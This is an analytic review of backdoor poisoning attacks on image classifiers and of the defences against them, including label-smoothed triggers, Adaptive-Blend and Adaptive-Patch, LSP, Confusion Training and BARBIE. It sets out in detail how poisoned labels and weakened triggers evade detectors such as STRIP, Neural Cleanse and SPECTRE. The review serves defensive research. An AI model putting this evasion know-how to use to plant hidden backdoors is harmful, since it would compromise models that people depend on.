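The smoothed attack used all four variants, each on 1% of the training images. The hard-label attack used only the most effective variant, on 4% of the images, so that both attacks altered the same number. The target was always class 2.

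Each table cell gives the result for the hard-label attack first and the smoothed attack second. The STRIP column gives the share of triggered inputs that STRIP accepted as clean when its threshold rejected 1% of clean inputs. The last column gives the Neural Cleanse outlier score, which counts as suspicious above 2. A dagger means that the target class did not have the smallest mask, so Neural Cleanse would not have singled it out.

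| Trigger and image set | Attack success rate (%) | Accepted by STRIP (%) | Neural Cleanse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, MNIST | 100 / 100 | 0 / 99.60 | 2.20 / 1.73† |
| BadNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.92 / 98.79 | 97.10 / 100 | 5.75 / 3.93 |
| BadNet, GTSRB | 100 / 100 | 0.2 / 98.85 | 5.94 / 3.83 |
| BadNet, CelebA | 100 / 99.98 | 0 / 98.80 | 4.77 / 2.16 |
| SIG, MNIST | 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 1.87 / 1.19 |
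| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 99.96 / 94.32 | 100 / 98.70 | 1.63† / 1.12† |
| SIG, GTSRB | 99.36 / 98.56 | 82.50 / 100 | 2.67 / 1.97 |
| SIG, CelebA | 99.87 / 96.67 | 19.50 / 99.95 | 3.83 / 1.07† |
| WaNet, MNIST | 98.95 / 100 | 1.80 / 100 | 1.57 / 1.26† |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.37 / 100 | 97.00 / 99.70 | 0.84† / 1.81† |
| WaNet, GTSRB | 99.57 / 99.64 | 68.00 / 100 | 2.98 / 1.49† |
| WaNet, CelebA | 99.87 / 99.77 | 27.75 / 100 | 1.15† / 1.31† |

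The smoothed attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of triggered images. Clean accuracy was at most 0.6 percentage points lower than with the hard-label attack, and in some cases slightly higher.

### What the success rates depend on

These success rates come from test images that carried all four triggers, whereas the hard-label attack needed only one. With a single trigger, the probability of the target class was about 50%, near the point where the model assigns the image to its original class again. Peng and colleagues report that two triggers were usually enough for an acceptable success rate.

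Each additional trigger makes the input easier to notice. With BadNet, an image with all four triggers has a checkerboard in every corner. With SIG, four waves of different frequencies together have twice the root-mean-square amplitude of one. The comparison keeps the number of altered training images equal but lets the smoothed attack change the test image more.

There is also an oddity in the SIG triggers. Peng and colleagues define the pattern in column j of an image with m columns as

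$$v(j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right), \qquad \Delta = 0.05$$

with f = 2, 4, 8 or 16. They resized the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB images to 32 columns. At f = 16 the sine is then sin(πj), which is zero in every column, so the fourth trigger is blank. If their code follows the printed formula, the attack had only three working SIG triggers on these two sets, and 1% of the training images had no visible change but a chance of a false label. This might partly explain why SIG on CIFAR-10 had the lowest success rate in the table. It can't be the whole explanation for SIG's weaker results, because the success rate also fell on CelebA, where the images have 64 columns and all four patterns are visible.

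### STRIP

The smoothed attack had its clearest effect on STRIP, which flags inputs whose predictions remain confident after blending with other images. For all three triggers on MNIST and for BadNet on GTSRB and CelebA, STRIP caught at least 98% of triggered inputs under the hard-label attack and at most 1.2% under the smoothed attack. For the other two triggers on CelebA, detection also fell from most inputs to almost none.

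The CIFAR-10 rows don't support the claim, because STRIP already accepted at least 97% of the hard-labeled triggers there. This is surprising, since Gao and colleagues, STRIP's inventors, missed none on the same image set. Peng and colleagues found that the triggered images did have a much lower mean entropy than the clean ones, but quite a few clean images also had very low entropy, so a threshold that rejected only 1% of clean images was too low to catch the triggers. A defender willing to reject more clean inputs would presumably have caught more of the hard-labeled attack. The results at the 1% threshold also don't show how much the smoothed attack changed the entropies, since nearly all the triggered images passed in either case.

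The number of active triggers matters here too, and Peng and colleagues do not give it for the STRIP test. For α = 0 and p<sub>n</sub> = 0.6, and with the remaining probability on one other class, the multi-trigger formula implies these entropies:

| Triggers on the image | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.17 |

The threshold was 0.28 bits in the CIFAR-10 model of Gao and colleagues mentioned earlier. By this calculation, an image with four triggers would fall below it if blending left the probabilities unchanged. Blending probably weakens the response and raises the entropy, so the calculation doesn't show that STRIP would have worked. It does show that adding triggers makes the model more confident in the target class but also makes the attack harder to conceal. If the STRIP inputs carried only one trigger, the 98.85% acceptance rate for BadNet on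 GTSRB should be paired with a target probability near 50%, not with the 100% success rate in the same row. A fair test would report, for each number of triggers, the share of inputs that are both classified as the target and accepted by STRIP.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that moves images into each class, performed better than STRIP. At its usual threshold, it identified the target class in seven of the twelve hard-label models and three of the twelve smoothed ones. Five attacks escaped detection even with hard labels, and smoothing let four more escape. One of those four, SIG on GTSRB, scored 1.97, just under the threshold.

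The three smoothed models that the detector still caught all used BadNet, the trigger with the smallest patch. Peng and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the larger cross-entropy that remains when a trigger produces less confident predictions. The search can reduce this cross-entropy by enlarging the patch.

The requirement that the patch move more than 99% of the images probably contributes too. One smoothed trigger is too weak to do that, so the search also has to find a second or third trigger or add some other change. In the earlier example, with a median mask size of 80 and a median distance of 10, a mask of 15 scored 4.4. A patch that covers two such triggers has a mask of 30 and scores 3.4, which is still suspicious. With three triggers, the mask is 45 and the score is 2.4, and the score falls below 2 only with all four, at a mask of 60. This could explain why smoothing lowered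 the BadNet scores on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB by about a third but left them well above the threshold.

### What the comparison leaves open

Besides its labels, the smoothed attack differs from the hard-label one in two ways. Each trigger appears on 1% of the training images instead of 4%, and the target class has four triggers instead of one. Either difference could make detection harder. Tran and colleagues' results suggest that, even with hard labels, a backdoor can be harder to find when the network has learned it less well.

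Planting four hard-labeled triggers at 1% each in one experiment and a single smoothed trigger at 4% in another would separate these effects, but Peng and colleagues report neither experiment. The drop from near-certainty to about 50% with one trigger is still hard to explain without the labels, because hard-label attacks often reach high confidence at rates of 1% or less. It is less certain how much of the change in the Neural Cleanse scores comes from the labels.

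There is little independent evidence on the attack, which seems to have no published replication. *HaS-Net* describes a related "low-confidence" attack and evaluates it against STRIP and four other defences. That attack gives poisoned samples uniformly distributed probabilistic labels, which suit settings such as federated learning, where the attacker takes part in training. Its threat model is therefore different, and its results cannot confirm the figures for sampled labels.

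The largest gap in the evaluation is that *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* includes no tests against defences that search the training set. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), which presents a concurrent attack, notes that Peng and colleagues evaluated theirs only against STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Peng and colleagues later retitled their paper *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors*, and anyone relying on the attack's resistance to training-set filters would need to check that version for such tests.

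The attack in these experiments would still leave a filter many poisoned images to detect. Suppose that on CIFAR-10 the 2,000 triggered images all come from the nine non-target classes and that p<sub>n</sub> is 0.6. About 1,200 of them then get the target label and make up 19% of that class, compared with 29% under the hard-label attack. Spectral signatures are guaranteed to separate poisoned from clean images if the squared gap between their means is large enough, and this threshold rises only from 21σ² under the hard-label attack to 31σ². The four triggers could make a larger difference if the network represents each of them separately. Each group would then be only about 5% of the class, and the threshold for one group alone would be roughly 124σ². Only a measurement on the trained network can show whether the four groups lie together or apart in the latent features.

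## Triggered images that keep their true labels: the adaptive attacks of 2023

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested an idea similar to that of Peng and colleagues against four filters that search the training set. Their paper, *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, earlier circulated as *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. They asked whether poisoned samples inevitably form a separate group in the latent features, or whether an attacker who only supplies data can prevent it.

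These attacks use only hard labels, but they are relevant to soft labels because they pair one trigger with several classes. The trigger therefore has a distribution of labels across the dataset, even though each image has only one.

### Payload and regularisation samples

The attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes and divides them at random into two groups. One group, the payload samples, gets the target label, and the other, the regularisation samples, keeps its true labels. Qi and colleagues call the share of regularisation samples the conservatism ratio, η. Unlike Peng and colleagues' attack, this one needs no clean model, because η is the same for every image.

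With ten equally common classes, a tenth of the regularisation samples belong to the target class anyway. The share of triggered images with the target label is therefore

$$(1-\eta) + \frac{\eta}{10}$$

The target class gets 55% of the labels on triggered images when η = 1/2 and 40% when η = 2/3, the two values in the experiments. Each of the other nine classes gets 5% or 6.7%, respectively. A network that used only the trigger would minimize cross-entropy with a logit gap of 2.4 or 1.8 between the target class and each other class. If all triggered images had hard target labels, the gap would keep growing.

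A real network also uses the rest of the image, which in a regularisation sample supports the correct label while the trigger supports the wrong one. The network therefore cannot let the trigger override everything else. Qi and colleagues expected this to weaken the network's response to the trigger and mix that response with the features of ordinary objects. The split is random, however, so nothing in an image shows which group it is in, and the network can fit both groups exactly only by memorising individual images.

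Regularisation also makes the backdoor less reliable. To compensate, Qi and colleagues put weaker triggers on the training images than on the test images. They built two attacks:

- Adaptive-Blend overlays a faint picture on the image. Training images get a random half of its 16 pieces, and test images get the whole picture at a slightly higher opacity.
- Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches. Each training image gets one of them, partly transparent, and each test image gets two, fully opaque.

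The variety of partial triggers has a second purpose, which is to scatter the poisoned samples in latent space.

### Detection on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples, or 0.3% of the training images. They added 150 regularisation samples for Adaptive-Blend and 300 for Adaptive-Patch. The four filters were spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE, which ranks samples after rescaling the features with robust estimates of their mean and covariance.

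The table compares each attack with a version that labels every triggered image with the target class. For Adaptive-Blend, this is the ordinary Blend attack, which also uses the full trigger in training. For Adaptive-Patch, it is an attack with the same patches but no regularisation samples. In the filter rows, the first number is the true positive rate (the share of payload samples deleted) and the second is the false positive rate (the share of clean images deleted). All values are percentages averaged over three runs.

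| | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Patches, target labels only | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a defence | 89.0 | 76.5 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 / 4.4 | 13.3 / 4.5 | 62.7 / 4.3 | 10.0 / 4.5 |
| Activation clustering | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 0 |
| SCAn | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1.2 | 92.0 / 11.5 | 0 / 0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 0.5 | 94.7 / 0.2 | 0 / 0.5 |

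The contrast between Blend and the two adaptive attacks is clearest with SPECTRE. After SPECTRE filtered the data and Qi and colleagues retrained the network, the attack success rate was 5.7% for Blend, 69.0% for Adaptive-Blend and 94.8% for Adaptive-Patch. Before filtering, clean accuracy was about 91.5% under both adaptive attacks, compared with 92.0% for a network trained without poison.

Activation clustering also missed every payload sample in the two comparison attacks, so its zeros are weak evidence about the effect of the labels. SCAn missed the ordinary Blend attack, so only the patch comparison is informative for SCAn.

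The poisoned and clean samples also did not overlap completely in latent space. Spectral signatures deleted 225 images from every class. This was 4.4% of the target class, but it included 13.3% and 10.0% of the payload samples, two to three times the share that random deletion would remove. A linear classifier trained to separate known poisoned samples from clean ones also found a remaining difference between them. The attacks were considerably easier to detect with 1,000 payload samples than with 150.

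Results on other image sets varied. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, SPECTRE found all the payload samples from an ordinary blended trigger and an ordinary patch, but none from the adaptive attacks. On GTSRB, it found none from either Blend or Adaptive-Blend. Spectral signatures did better there, finding 43.0% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples and 74.4% of Adaptive-Patch's, but it also deleted 18% and 25% of the clean images, respectively.

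### Separating the labels from the weaker triggers

Qi and colleagues ran experiments that separate the effects of the method's two parts. Each cell below gives the attack success rate before any defence, followed by SPECTRE's true positive rate, for blended triggers on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger on the training images | All have the target label | Half keep their true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at test time | 89.0 / 96.4 | 52.1 / 28.0 |
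| Weaker and partial | 89.0 / 67.3 | 76.5 / 6.9 |

The true labels account for most of the concealment. They lowered detection by 68 percentage points with the full trigger and by 60 with the weaker one. Weakening the trigger lowered detection by 29 points without the true labels and by 21 with them. Its main contribution was to recover about two-thirds of the attack success lost by keeping the true labels.

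The right-hand column also has twice as many triggered images, because Qi and colleagues added the 150 regularisation samples to the 150 payload samples. The larger number alone can't explain the lower detection rate, because when they ran the ordinary Blend attack with 300 target-labeled images, SPECTRE found 98.7% of them.

Two further results point the same way. In the patch comparison, both attacks used the same triggers, and true labels alone reduced SCAn's true positive rate from 92.0% to 0 and SPECTRE's from 94.7% to 0. For Adaptive-Blend, detection also fell steadily as regularisation samples were added to a fixed payload:

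| Regularisation samples | Attack success before defence (%) | Found by SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0 | 67.3 |
| 50 | 86.5 | 45.3 |
| 100 | 83.9 | 37.1 |
| 150 | 76.5 | 6.9 |
| 200 | 74.1 | 0 |
| 450 | 56.5 | 0 |

These averages may hide a more abrupt change. Some of the detection rates for other attacks in the paper are exactly 33.3% or 66.7%, as would happen if a filter found everything in some of the three runs and nothing in the rest. A rate of 37.1% could mean that SPECTRE found about a third of the payload in each run or nearly all of it in just one.

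Qi and colleagues found that stronger triggers at test time succeeded more often but were easier for STRIP, a filter on incoming images, to detect. When STRIP rejected 10% of clean inputs, it caught 99.0% of test images with two opaque patches, a trigger that succeeded 97.5% of the time. Weakening the two patches lowered detection to 35.0% and attack success to 59.7%. Using a single patch lowered them to 5.3% and 25.6%. Adaptive-Patch therefore hides well from filters on the training set, but it hides from a filter on incoming images only if the attacker accepts a much lower success rate.

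### SCAn: comparing a class with the normal spread of features

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, had already hidden a backdoor by leaving some labels unchanged. Their attack, TaCT, adds the trigger to images from one source class and relabels them as the target class. It also adds the trigger to "cover" images from a few other classes but keeps their true labels, so the network learns to predict the target class only for triggered images from the source class. On GTSRB, activation clustering had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes to detect 95% of the infected ones.

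They designed SCAn to detect this attack. It makes two assumptions about the latent features r of an image in class t. The first is that they are the sum of an identity μ<sub>t</sub>, which is the same for the whole class, and a variation ε:

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

The second is that ε has the same distribution in every clean class. In face recognition, for example, the identity is the person, and the variation includes pose, lighting and expression. If pose and lighting vary similarly for different people, a defender can learn from any clean classes how widely an uninfected class should spread.

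SCAn estimates the covariance S of the variation from a small clean dataset. It then divides each class into two groups with means μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> and calculates how much better two groups fit the features than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^{\top}S^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^{\top}S^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big]$$

Here j is the group to which SCAn assigns the image. SCAn treats a class as suspicious if its J is far above the median of all classes. On GTSRB, this rule identified 95% of the classes infected by TaCT and flagged 0.15% of clean ones. For most of these tests, Tang and colleagues used 2% payload images, far more than the 0.3% in the adaptive attacks, and 1% cover images.

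The smaller number probably matters a great deal. SCAn's split is close to k-means with two clusters, applied after rescaling the features so that clean classes have a variance of 1 in every direction. Suppose n<sub>1</sub> poisoned and n<sub>2</sub> clean images have means a distance D apart on this scale. Separating them perfectly raises J by

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2$$

Splitting n<sub>2</sub> clean images in half raises J by about 2n<sub>2</sub>/π if their features are normally distributed. With 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, separating the poisoned images from the clean ones gives a higher J than this only if the distance D is above 4.7. With 300 poisoned images, a distance of 3.4 is enough. The results for ordinary Blend fit this calculation, since SCAn found none of the poisoned images when there were 150 but 94.7% of them when there were 300.

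SCAn doesn't assume that plain clustering of one class will reveal the poison, but it still needs the poisoned group to be large enough or far enough from the clean images. The adaptive attacks keep the group small and bring it closer to the clean images, so using other classes as a reference doesn't recover detection.

### A larger network and a wider search

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give a less favourable picture of the attacks in a companion paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 and added their own filter, Confusion Training. The table gives true and false positive rates in percent. The payload was 0.3% of the training images, except for Adaptive-Blend on GTSRB, where it was 0.5%.

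| Filter | Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, GTSRB | Adaptive-Patch, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 51.6 / 4.4 | 1.1 / 4.5 | 43.4 / 17.9 | 64.7 / 25.4 |
| Activation clustering | 0 / 3.6 | 0 / 2.8 | 0 / 6.9 | 0 / 4.1 |
| SCAn | 0 / 1.6 | 0 / 2.0 | 0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.8 |
| SPECTRE | 90.2 / 2.0 | 77.8 / 2.0 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 3.7 |
| Confusion Training | 96.2 / 3.5 | 96.0 / 2.8 | 98.3 / 1.6 | 94.2 / 2.6 |

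SPECTRE now detected most of the payload samples on CIFAR-10, where it had previously detected almost none. Qi and colleagues point to the change of network as the reason. In their visualisations, Adaptive-Blend's poisoned samples separated much more clearly from clean ones in the standard ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, than in the ResNet-20, which has 270,000. If they are right, part of the overlap in the 2023 experiments came from the small network rather than the labels.

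The two papers also used SPECTRE differently. In the 2023 experiments, it deleted samples only from the class it ranked most suspicious, whereas in the companion paper it deleted them from the most suspicious half of the classes. This could explain some of the earlier results in which SPECTRE found none of the payload. Deleting 225 images at random from the target class would have caught about 4% of the payload, so finding none in three runs suggests that SPECTRE usually searched the wrong class. The 2023 paper's results on a VGG-16 network also support this. Spectral signatures, which searches every class, found more than half of the payload for both attacks, while SPECTRE again found none.

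The number of regularisation samples also differed between the papers, so the published results don't show how much each change contributed. SPECTRE still found nothing on GTSRB, even with a wider search. The low rates from 2023 are therefore stronger evidence that particular filters failed in particular settings than that the poisoned features were indistinguishable.

### Confusion Training: destroying the ordinary task first

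Spectral signatures and SCAn examine a network that has learned the backdoor in the normal way, so the attacker can influence the features they rely on. Confusion Training instead trains a network that is deliberately bad at the ordinary task but still responds to a trigger. It needs a small set of clean images, 2,000 in the main experiments, and works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset, including any poison.
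2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect data and clean images with random wrong labels. Give the mislabeled images 19 times the weight, and draw new wrong labels at every step so that the network cannot memorise them.
3. Keep the suspect samples with the lowest loss and start again with those. Over six rounds, the retained share shrinks from a half to a hundredth of the dataset.
4. Use the final network's features to identify likely target classes, then delete the samples in those classes whose labels the network still predicts.

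The wrong labels break the connection between an image's content and its class but leave the trigger's connection to the target class intact, because the clean images contain no trigger. The method thus assumes that a network can still fit the poisoned samples after it has lost the ability to classify clean images correctly.

Keeping the true labels on some triggered images weakens this assumption only slightly. On CIFAR-10, between 40% and 55% of the triggered images in the companion paper had the target label, and no other class had more than 7%. If the image content no longer helps predict the label, the target class is still by far the best guess for an image with the trigger. A random mixture of labels can make the trigger less dominant in normal training while leaving it useful as a predictor.

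The regularisation samples may even help the defender once most of the payload has been removed. SPECTRE missed about 22% of Adaptive-Patch's payload on CIFAR-10 (about 33 images), yet the retrained network's attack success rate was only 1.1%. The 150 regularisation samples probably outweighed the remaining payload and trained the network to ignore the trigger. After Confusion Training, the success rates of both attacks were at most 2.2% on either dataset.

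Confusion Training took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for spectral signatures, and was unreliable with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 networks. With only 250 clean images, it deleted about a fifth of the clean training data under each adaptive attack. Qi and colleagues also tried triggers that should be harder for it to detect. It found 86.6% of the poisoned images when the trigger moved each class to the next one rather than to a single target, and 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation of the image. They describe the method as an empirical defence without a guarantee.

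Other researchers report success against the same attacks with methods that work on the trained model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes a detector that performs well against Adaptive-Blend by isolating the backdoor's features from those of the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes the attacks' strength to a close coupling between the ordinary task and the backdoor. Its unlearning method reduced average attack success to below 8% even in experiments that strengthened this coupling by pulling poisoned features towards those of the target class.

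### Clean-label attacks and the Checkerboard trigger

The evidence conflicts on whether latent overlap depends on mixed labels. If it does, clean-label attacks should be easy to detect, since all their poisoned images have the target label and belong to the target class. In the companion paper's CIFAR-10 tests, activation clustering found none of the samples poisoned by the attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, but SCAn, SPECTRE and Confusion Training found all of them. The attack from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* produced poisoned features that hardly separated from the clean ones, although it changed no labels.

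A newer attack, *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), makes far smaller changes to the dataset. It adds a faint pattern of alternating light and dark pixels to images of the target class. With 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, or 0.04% of the training set, it succeeded on up to 95.72% of triggered inputs. Poisoning 0.4% of a 100-class ImageNet subset gave a success rate above 83%. Yang and colleagues tested 19 defences and concluded that none consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of utility.

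That conclusion concerns removal, which can fail even when the latent representations don't overlap. Twenty images are 0.4% of a CIFAR-10 class. By the same calculation as for SCAn, separating them gives a higher J than splitting the clean images in half only if their mean is more than 12.6 standard deviations from the clean mean. A filter of this kind could therefore miss a group that is quite distinct but very small.

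The Checkerboard trigger is also designed to stand out in the pixels. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs tend to be similar, so even a faint alternating pattern is large relative to normal variation. Yang and colleagues chose the pattern to maximise that ratio, which makes the trigger easy for a network to learn. Showing that the poisoned features overlap with the clean ones would require measuring the distance between the two groups in the trained network, with enough poisoned images to rule out rarity as the explanation.

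## Probability vectors as labels: Label Smoothing Poisoning

The attackers in the previous two sections submit hard labels, so the mixture of classes exists only across many images. An attacker who runs the training can put the mixture into every label. Li and colleagues describe such an attack, Label Smoothing Poisoning (LSP), in *LSP Framework*. Their attacker is a firm that trains models for customers or publishes pretrained ones. The defender has only the finished model and some clean images.

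### The same vector on every triggered image

To build the label, the attacker assigns a logit of a to the target class and 1 to every other class, then applies the softmax. With C classes, the target class gets the probability

$$q_t = \frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + (C-1)\,e}$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. An infinite a gives back the hard label, and a must exceed 1 for the target class to win. The attack leaves the trigger alone, so it combines with most existing ones.

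With ten classes and a = 3.5, the target class gets a probability of 0.575 and each other class gets 0.047. Peng and colleagues needed several triggers because a single one left the target class nearly tied with the image's own class. The LSP label gives the image's own class the same probability as every other non-target class, so the target class wins with one trigger, by a logit gap of a − 1 (2.5 here). Even at a = 2, where the target class gets only 0.23, each other class gets 0.085. The labels also contain no sampling noise, so the network has no individual labels to memorise.

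### Cancelling the advantage of a small trigger

The attack targets defences that reconstruct triggers, such as Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to a given class. Li and colleagues point out that such methods minimise the sum of a classification term and a regularisation term. The classification term is low when the model assigns the patched images to that class with high confidence. The regularisation term is low when the patch looks like a trigger, for example because it is small.

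A benign model needs a larger patch than a backdoored one, so its regularisation term is higher. Earlier attackers tried to remove this difference by using larger or less regular triggers. LSP leaves the trigger as it is and raises the classification term until the total is no lower than in a benign model:

$$L_{\text{poi}} + R_{\text{poi}} \;\ge\; L_{\text{ben}} + R_{\text{ben}}$$

Here L is the classification term, R is the regularisation term, and the subscripts stand for the poisoned and the benign model. In Neural Cleanse, R is the mask norm times a weight λ. The benign model's L is close to zero because its large patch works with high confidence. Leaving it out gives, apart from a small safety margin,

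$$-\ln p_t \;\ge\; \lambda\,\big(\|m_{\text{ben}}\| - \|m_{\text{poi}}\|\big)$$

where p<sub>t</sub> is the model's confidence in the target class on triggered images.

The inequality compares two models, but the search runs inside one, so the inequality predicts the search's outcome only if the backdoored model still has the large patches of a benign one. The mask sizes Li and colleagues report suggest that it does, since the classes other than the target needed masks of about the same size in both kinds of model.

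An attacker can also compensate only up to a limit, which rises with the number of classes. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, the target class must stay above 0.1 to have the highest probability, so the loss must stay below ln 10, or about 2.3. With 200 classes, the limit is about 5.3.

### Varying the confidence

Li and colleagues tested the inequality by training models with different values of a and running the Neural Cleanse search with λ fixed. They kept only the part of each recovered patch that overlapped the real trigger and measured how often it set off the backdoor. The mask norm was 50.06 for benign models and 14.28 for models with a hard-label backdoor. At λ = 0.001, the right-hand side of the inequality is therefore 0.036, and the search should miss the trigger when the confidence is below 96.5%. In the experiment, the recovered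 patches rarely set off the backdoor for values of a up to 6, which corresponds to a confidence of 94.3%. Above that, their success rate rose quickly.

At λ = 0.01, the right-hand side was 0.345, so the predicted limit was a confidence of 71%. The observed limit was around a = 4.5, or 79%. One prediction is a little too high and the other a little too low, but the limit moved in the predicted direction when λ changed. The confidences match the label formula to the last digit, so they are probably the labels' values rather than outputs measured on triggered images.

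The experiment leaves out two parts of Neural Cleanse. The detector adjusts λ during the search, which changes the right-hand side of the inequality, and compares the mask sizes of all classes before it flags a model.

*Gradient Shaping*, by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, argues that trigger reconstruction can also fail when small changes to the trigger switch the backdoor off, because gradient descent then has to land almost exactly on the right pattern. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the amount of change a trigger tolerated explained about 60% of the variation in how well Neural Cleanse detected the attack. One of the ten, abbreviated LSBA, appears to be Peng and colleagues' label-smoothed attack. A trigger that produces the target label by only a narrow margin probably tolerates less change, so low confidence could hinder the search in both ways. Only Li and colleagues' account directly predicts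 that the limit changes with λ.

### Detection results

Li and colleagues trained 100 hard-label and 100 LSP models for each of six triggers, along with 400 benign models across four datasets. Besides Neural Cleanse, they tested two other detectors:

- ABS (2019) assumes that a backdoor works through a few compromised neurons. It looks for a trigger that activates such a neuron while the rest of its layer stays quiet, and it also penalises large masks and visible changes to the image.
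- ExRay (2022) checks triggers that another method has reconstructed, by comparing the features of the patched images with those of clean ones.

The table gives percentages, with the hard-label result first and the LSP result second. The second column is the target class's share of the LSP label, calculated from the formula. If each comparison used 100 benign and 100 backdoored models, as seems likely from the totals, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

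| Trigger and dataset | Target's share of label | Attack success | Neural Cleanse accuracy | ABS accuracy | ExRay accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, Fashion-MNIST | 57.5 | 98.3 / 97.9 | 69.5 / 51.0 | 91.0 / 66.0 | 64.0 / 56.5 |
| Label-consistent, Fashion-MNIST | 62.3 | 99.5 / 99.1 | 50.5 / 49.0 | 57.0 / 59.0 | 56.0 / 51.0 |
| Random square, CIFAR-10 | 23.2 | 100 / 99.9 | 73.5 / 51.0 | 65.0 / 60.5 | 80.5 / 65.5 |
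| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 29.0 | 91.9 / 92.5 | not tested | 50.0 / 50.0 | 51.0 / 50.0 |
| Colour shift, GTSRB | 4.2 | 100 / 99.4 | not tested | 62.0 / 56.0 | 97.0 / 56.5 |
| Blend, TinyImageNet | 1.3 | 100 / 99.4 | not tested | 88.0 / 55.5 | 74.0 / 53.5 |

Attack success never fell by more than 0.6 percentage points, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The attacks poisoned 5% to 10% of the data for most triggers and 50% for the label-consistent one, so the experiment doesn't show whether LSP works at the 0.3% rate used in the adaptive attacks.

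The label-consistent and WaNet rows provide almost no evidence about soft labels, because the detectors were already close to guessing on the hard-label versions. ABS also scored low on the hard-label versions of the random square and the colour shift, and its drops of 4.5 and 6 points amount to 9 and 12 models out of 200. The better evidence comes from comparisons in which the detector worked on the hard-label version, most clearly ExRay on the colour shift and ABS on Blend.

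Neural Cleanse had little margin even against hard-label BadNet. The target class needed a mask of only 8 to 10, but the masks of benign classes varied from 26 to 72, which makes an outlier hard to establish. For models that target class 0, the average mask sizes give the target class an outlier score of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. The LSP versions raised the target class's mask to between 22 and 66, within 10 of the benign value in every case, and lowered the score for class 0 to about 0.35.

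Under LSP, ABS kept some of its ability to detect BadNet. Its average score for the target class fell from 0.995 to 0.505 when the target was class 2, but it was 0.931 for class 1 and 0.893 for class 5. Li and colleagues do not explain why classes 1 and 5 differ from the rest.

### Indirect evidence about poisoned samples

All of these tests inspect a finished model. They show that low confidence on triggered inputs can hide a backdoor from trigger reconstruction, but this is only indirect evidence about filters such as spectral signatures. Li and colleagues infer from the similar mask sizes that LSP barely changes the feature space, but they did not measure the distance between poisoned and clean latent features. Mask size measures how much an image must change to cross into a class, which doesn't show where the poisoned samples lie within that class.

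If a defender obtained this training set, they could find the poisoned samples without a statistical filter. The clean images have ordinary hard labels, so any sample whose label is a vector with ten non-zero entries is poisoned. An attacker can hide such a vector only in a setting where clean labels are vectors too.

The low confidence may also reveal the attack after deployment. If the trained model reproduces its training labels, it gives the target class a probability of about 4% for a triggered traffic sign and about 1% for a triggered TinyImageNet picture. A system that doesn't act on predictions below 50% would reject both, as well as the two CIFAR-10 triggers. The BadNet label was enough to evade Neural Cleanse on Fashion-MNIST and would pass this check, so an attacker can avoid the problem in at least some cases.

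### BARBIE: which features dominate

Newer model inspection relies less on finding the trigger itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, measure how easily the latent features of one class override those of another. They split the network at a middle layer, mix a latent representation of class b with one of class k, and feed the mixture to the remaining layers. The relative competition score is the smallest share of k that changes the prediction from b to k:

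$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k} = \min\{\beta : f_c\big((1-\beta)\,v_b + \beta\,v_k\big) = k\}$$

Here f<sub>c</sub> is the part of the network after the split. A high score means b's features are hard to override. In a preliminary test with CIFAR-10 images, class 0 had an average score of 0.52 in a benign model and 0.65 when it was the target of an ordinary patch trigger. With Adaptive-Patch, the average was 0.35. BARBIE therefore treats both unusually high and low scores as suspicious.

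The defender has no triggered images, so BARBIE constructs the representations by optimisation. For each class, it finds one vector that makes the later layers predict that class, and another that does so while suppressing the other classes. It then computes the score for every pair of classes and compares the individual scores, their averages and their distribution with the ranges found in known benign models. The defender needs no images but does need these benign models, and Zhang and colleagues used 60 per dataset.

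On four small image sets, BARBIE detected at least 99.6% of Adaptive-Patch models and all Adaptive-Blend models, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 3.7%. It also detected nearly every model whose attacker had added a training loss that pulled the representations of triggered inputs towards those of the target class. When benign CIFAR-10 models were unavailable and Zhang and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST models as the reference, average detection fell to 79%.

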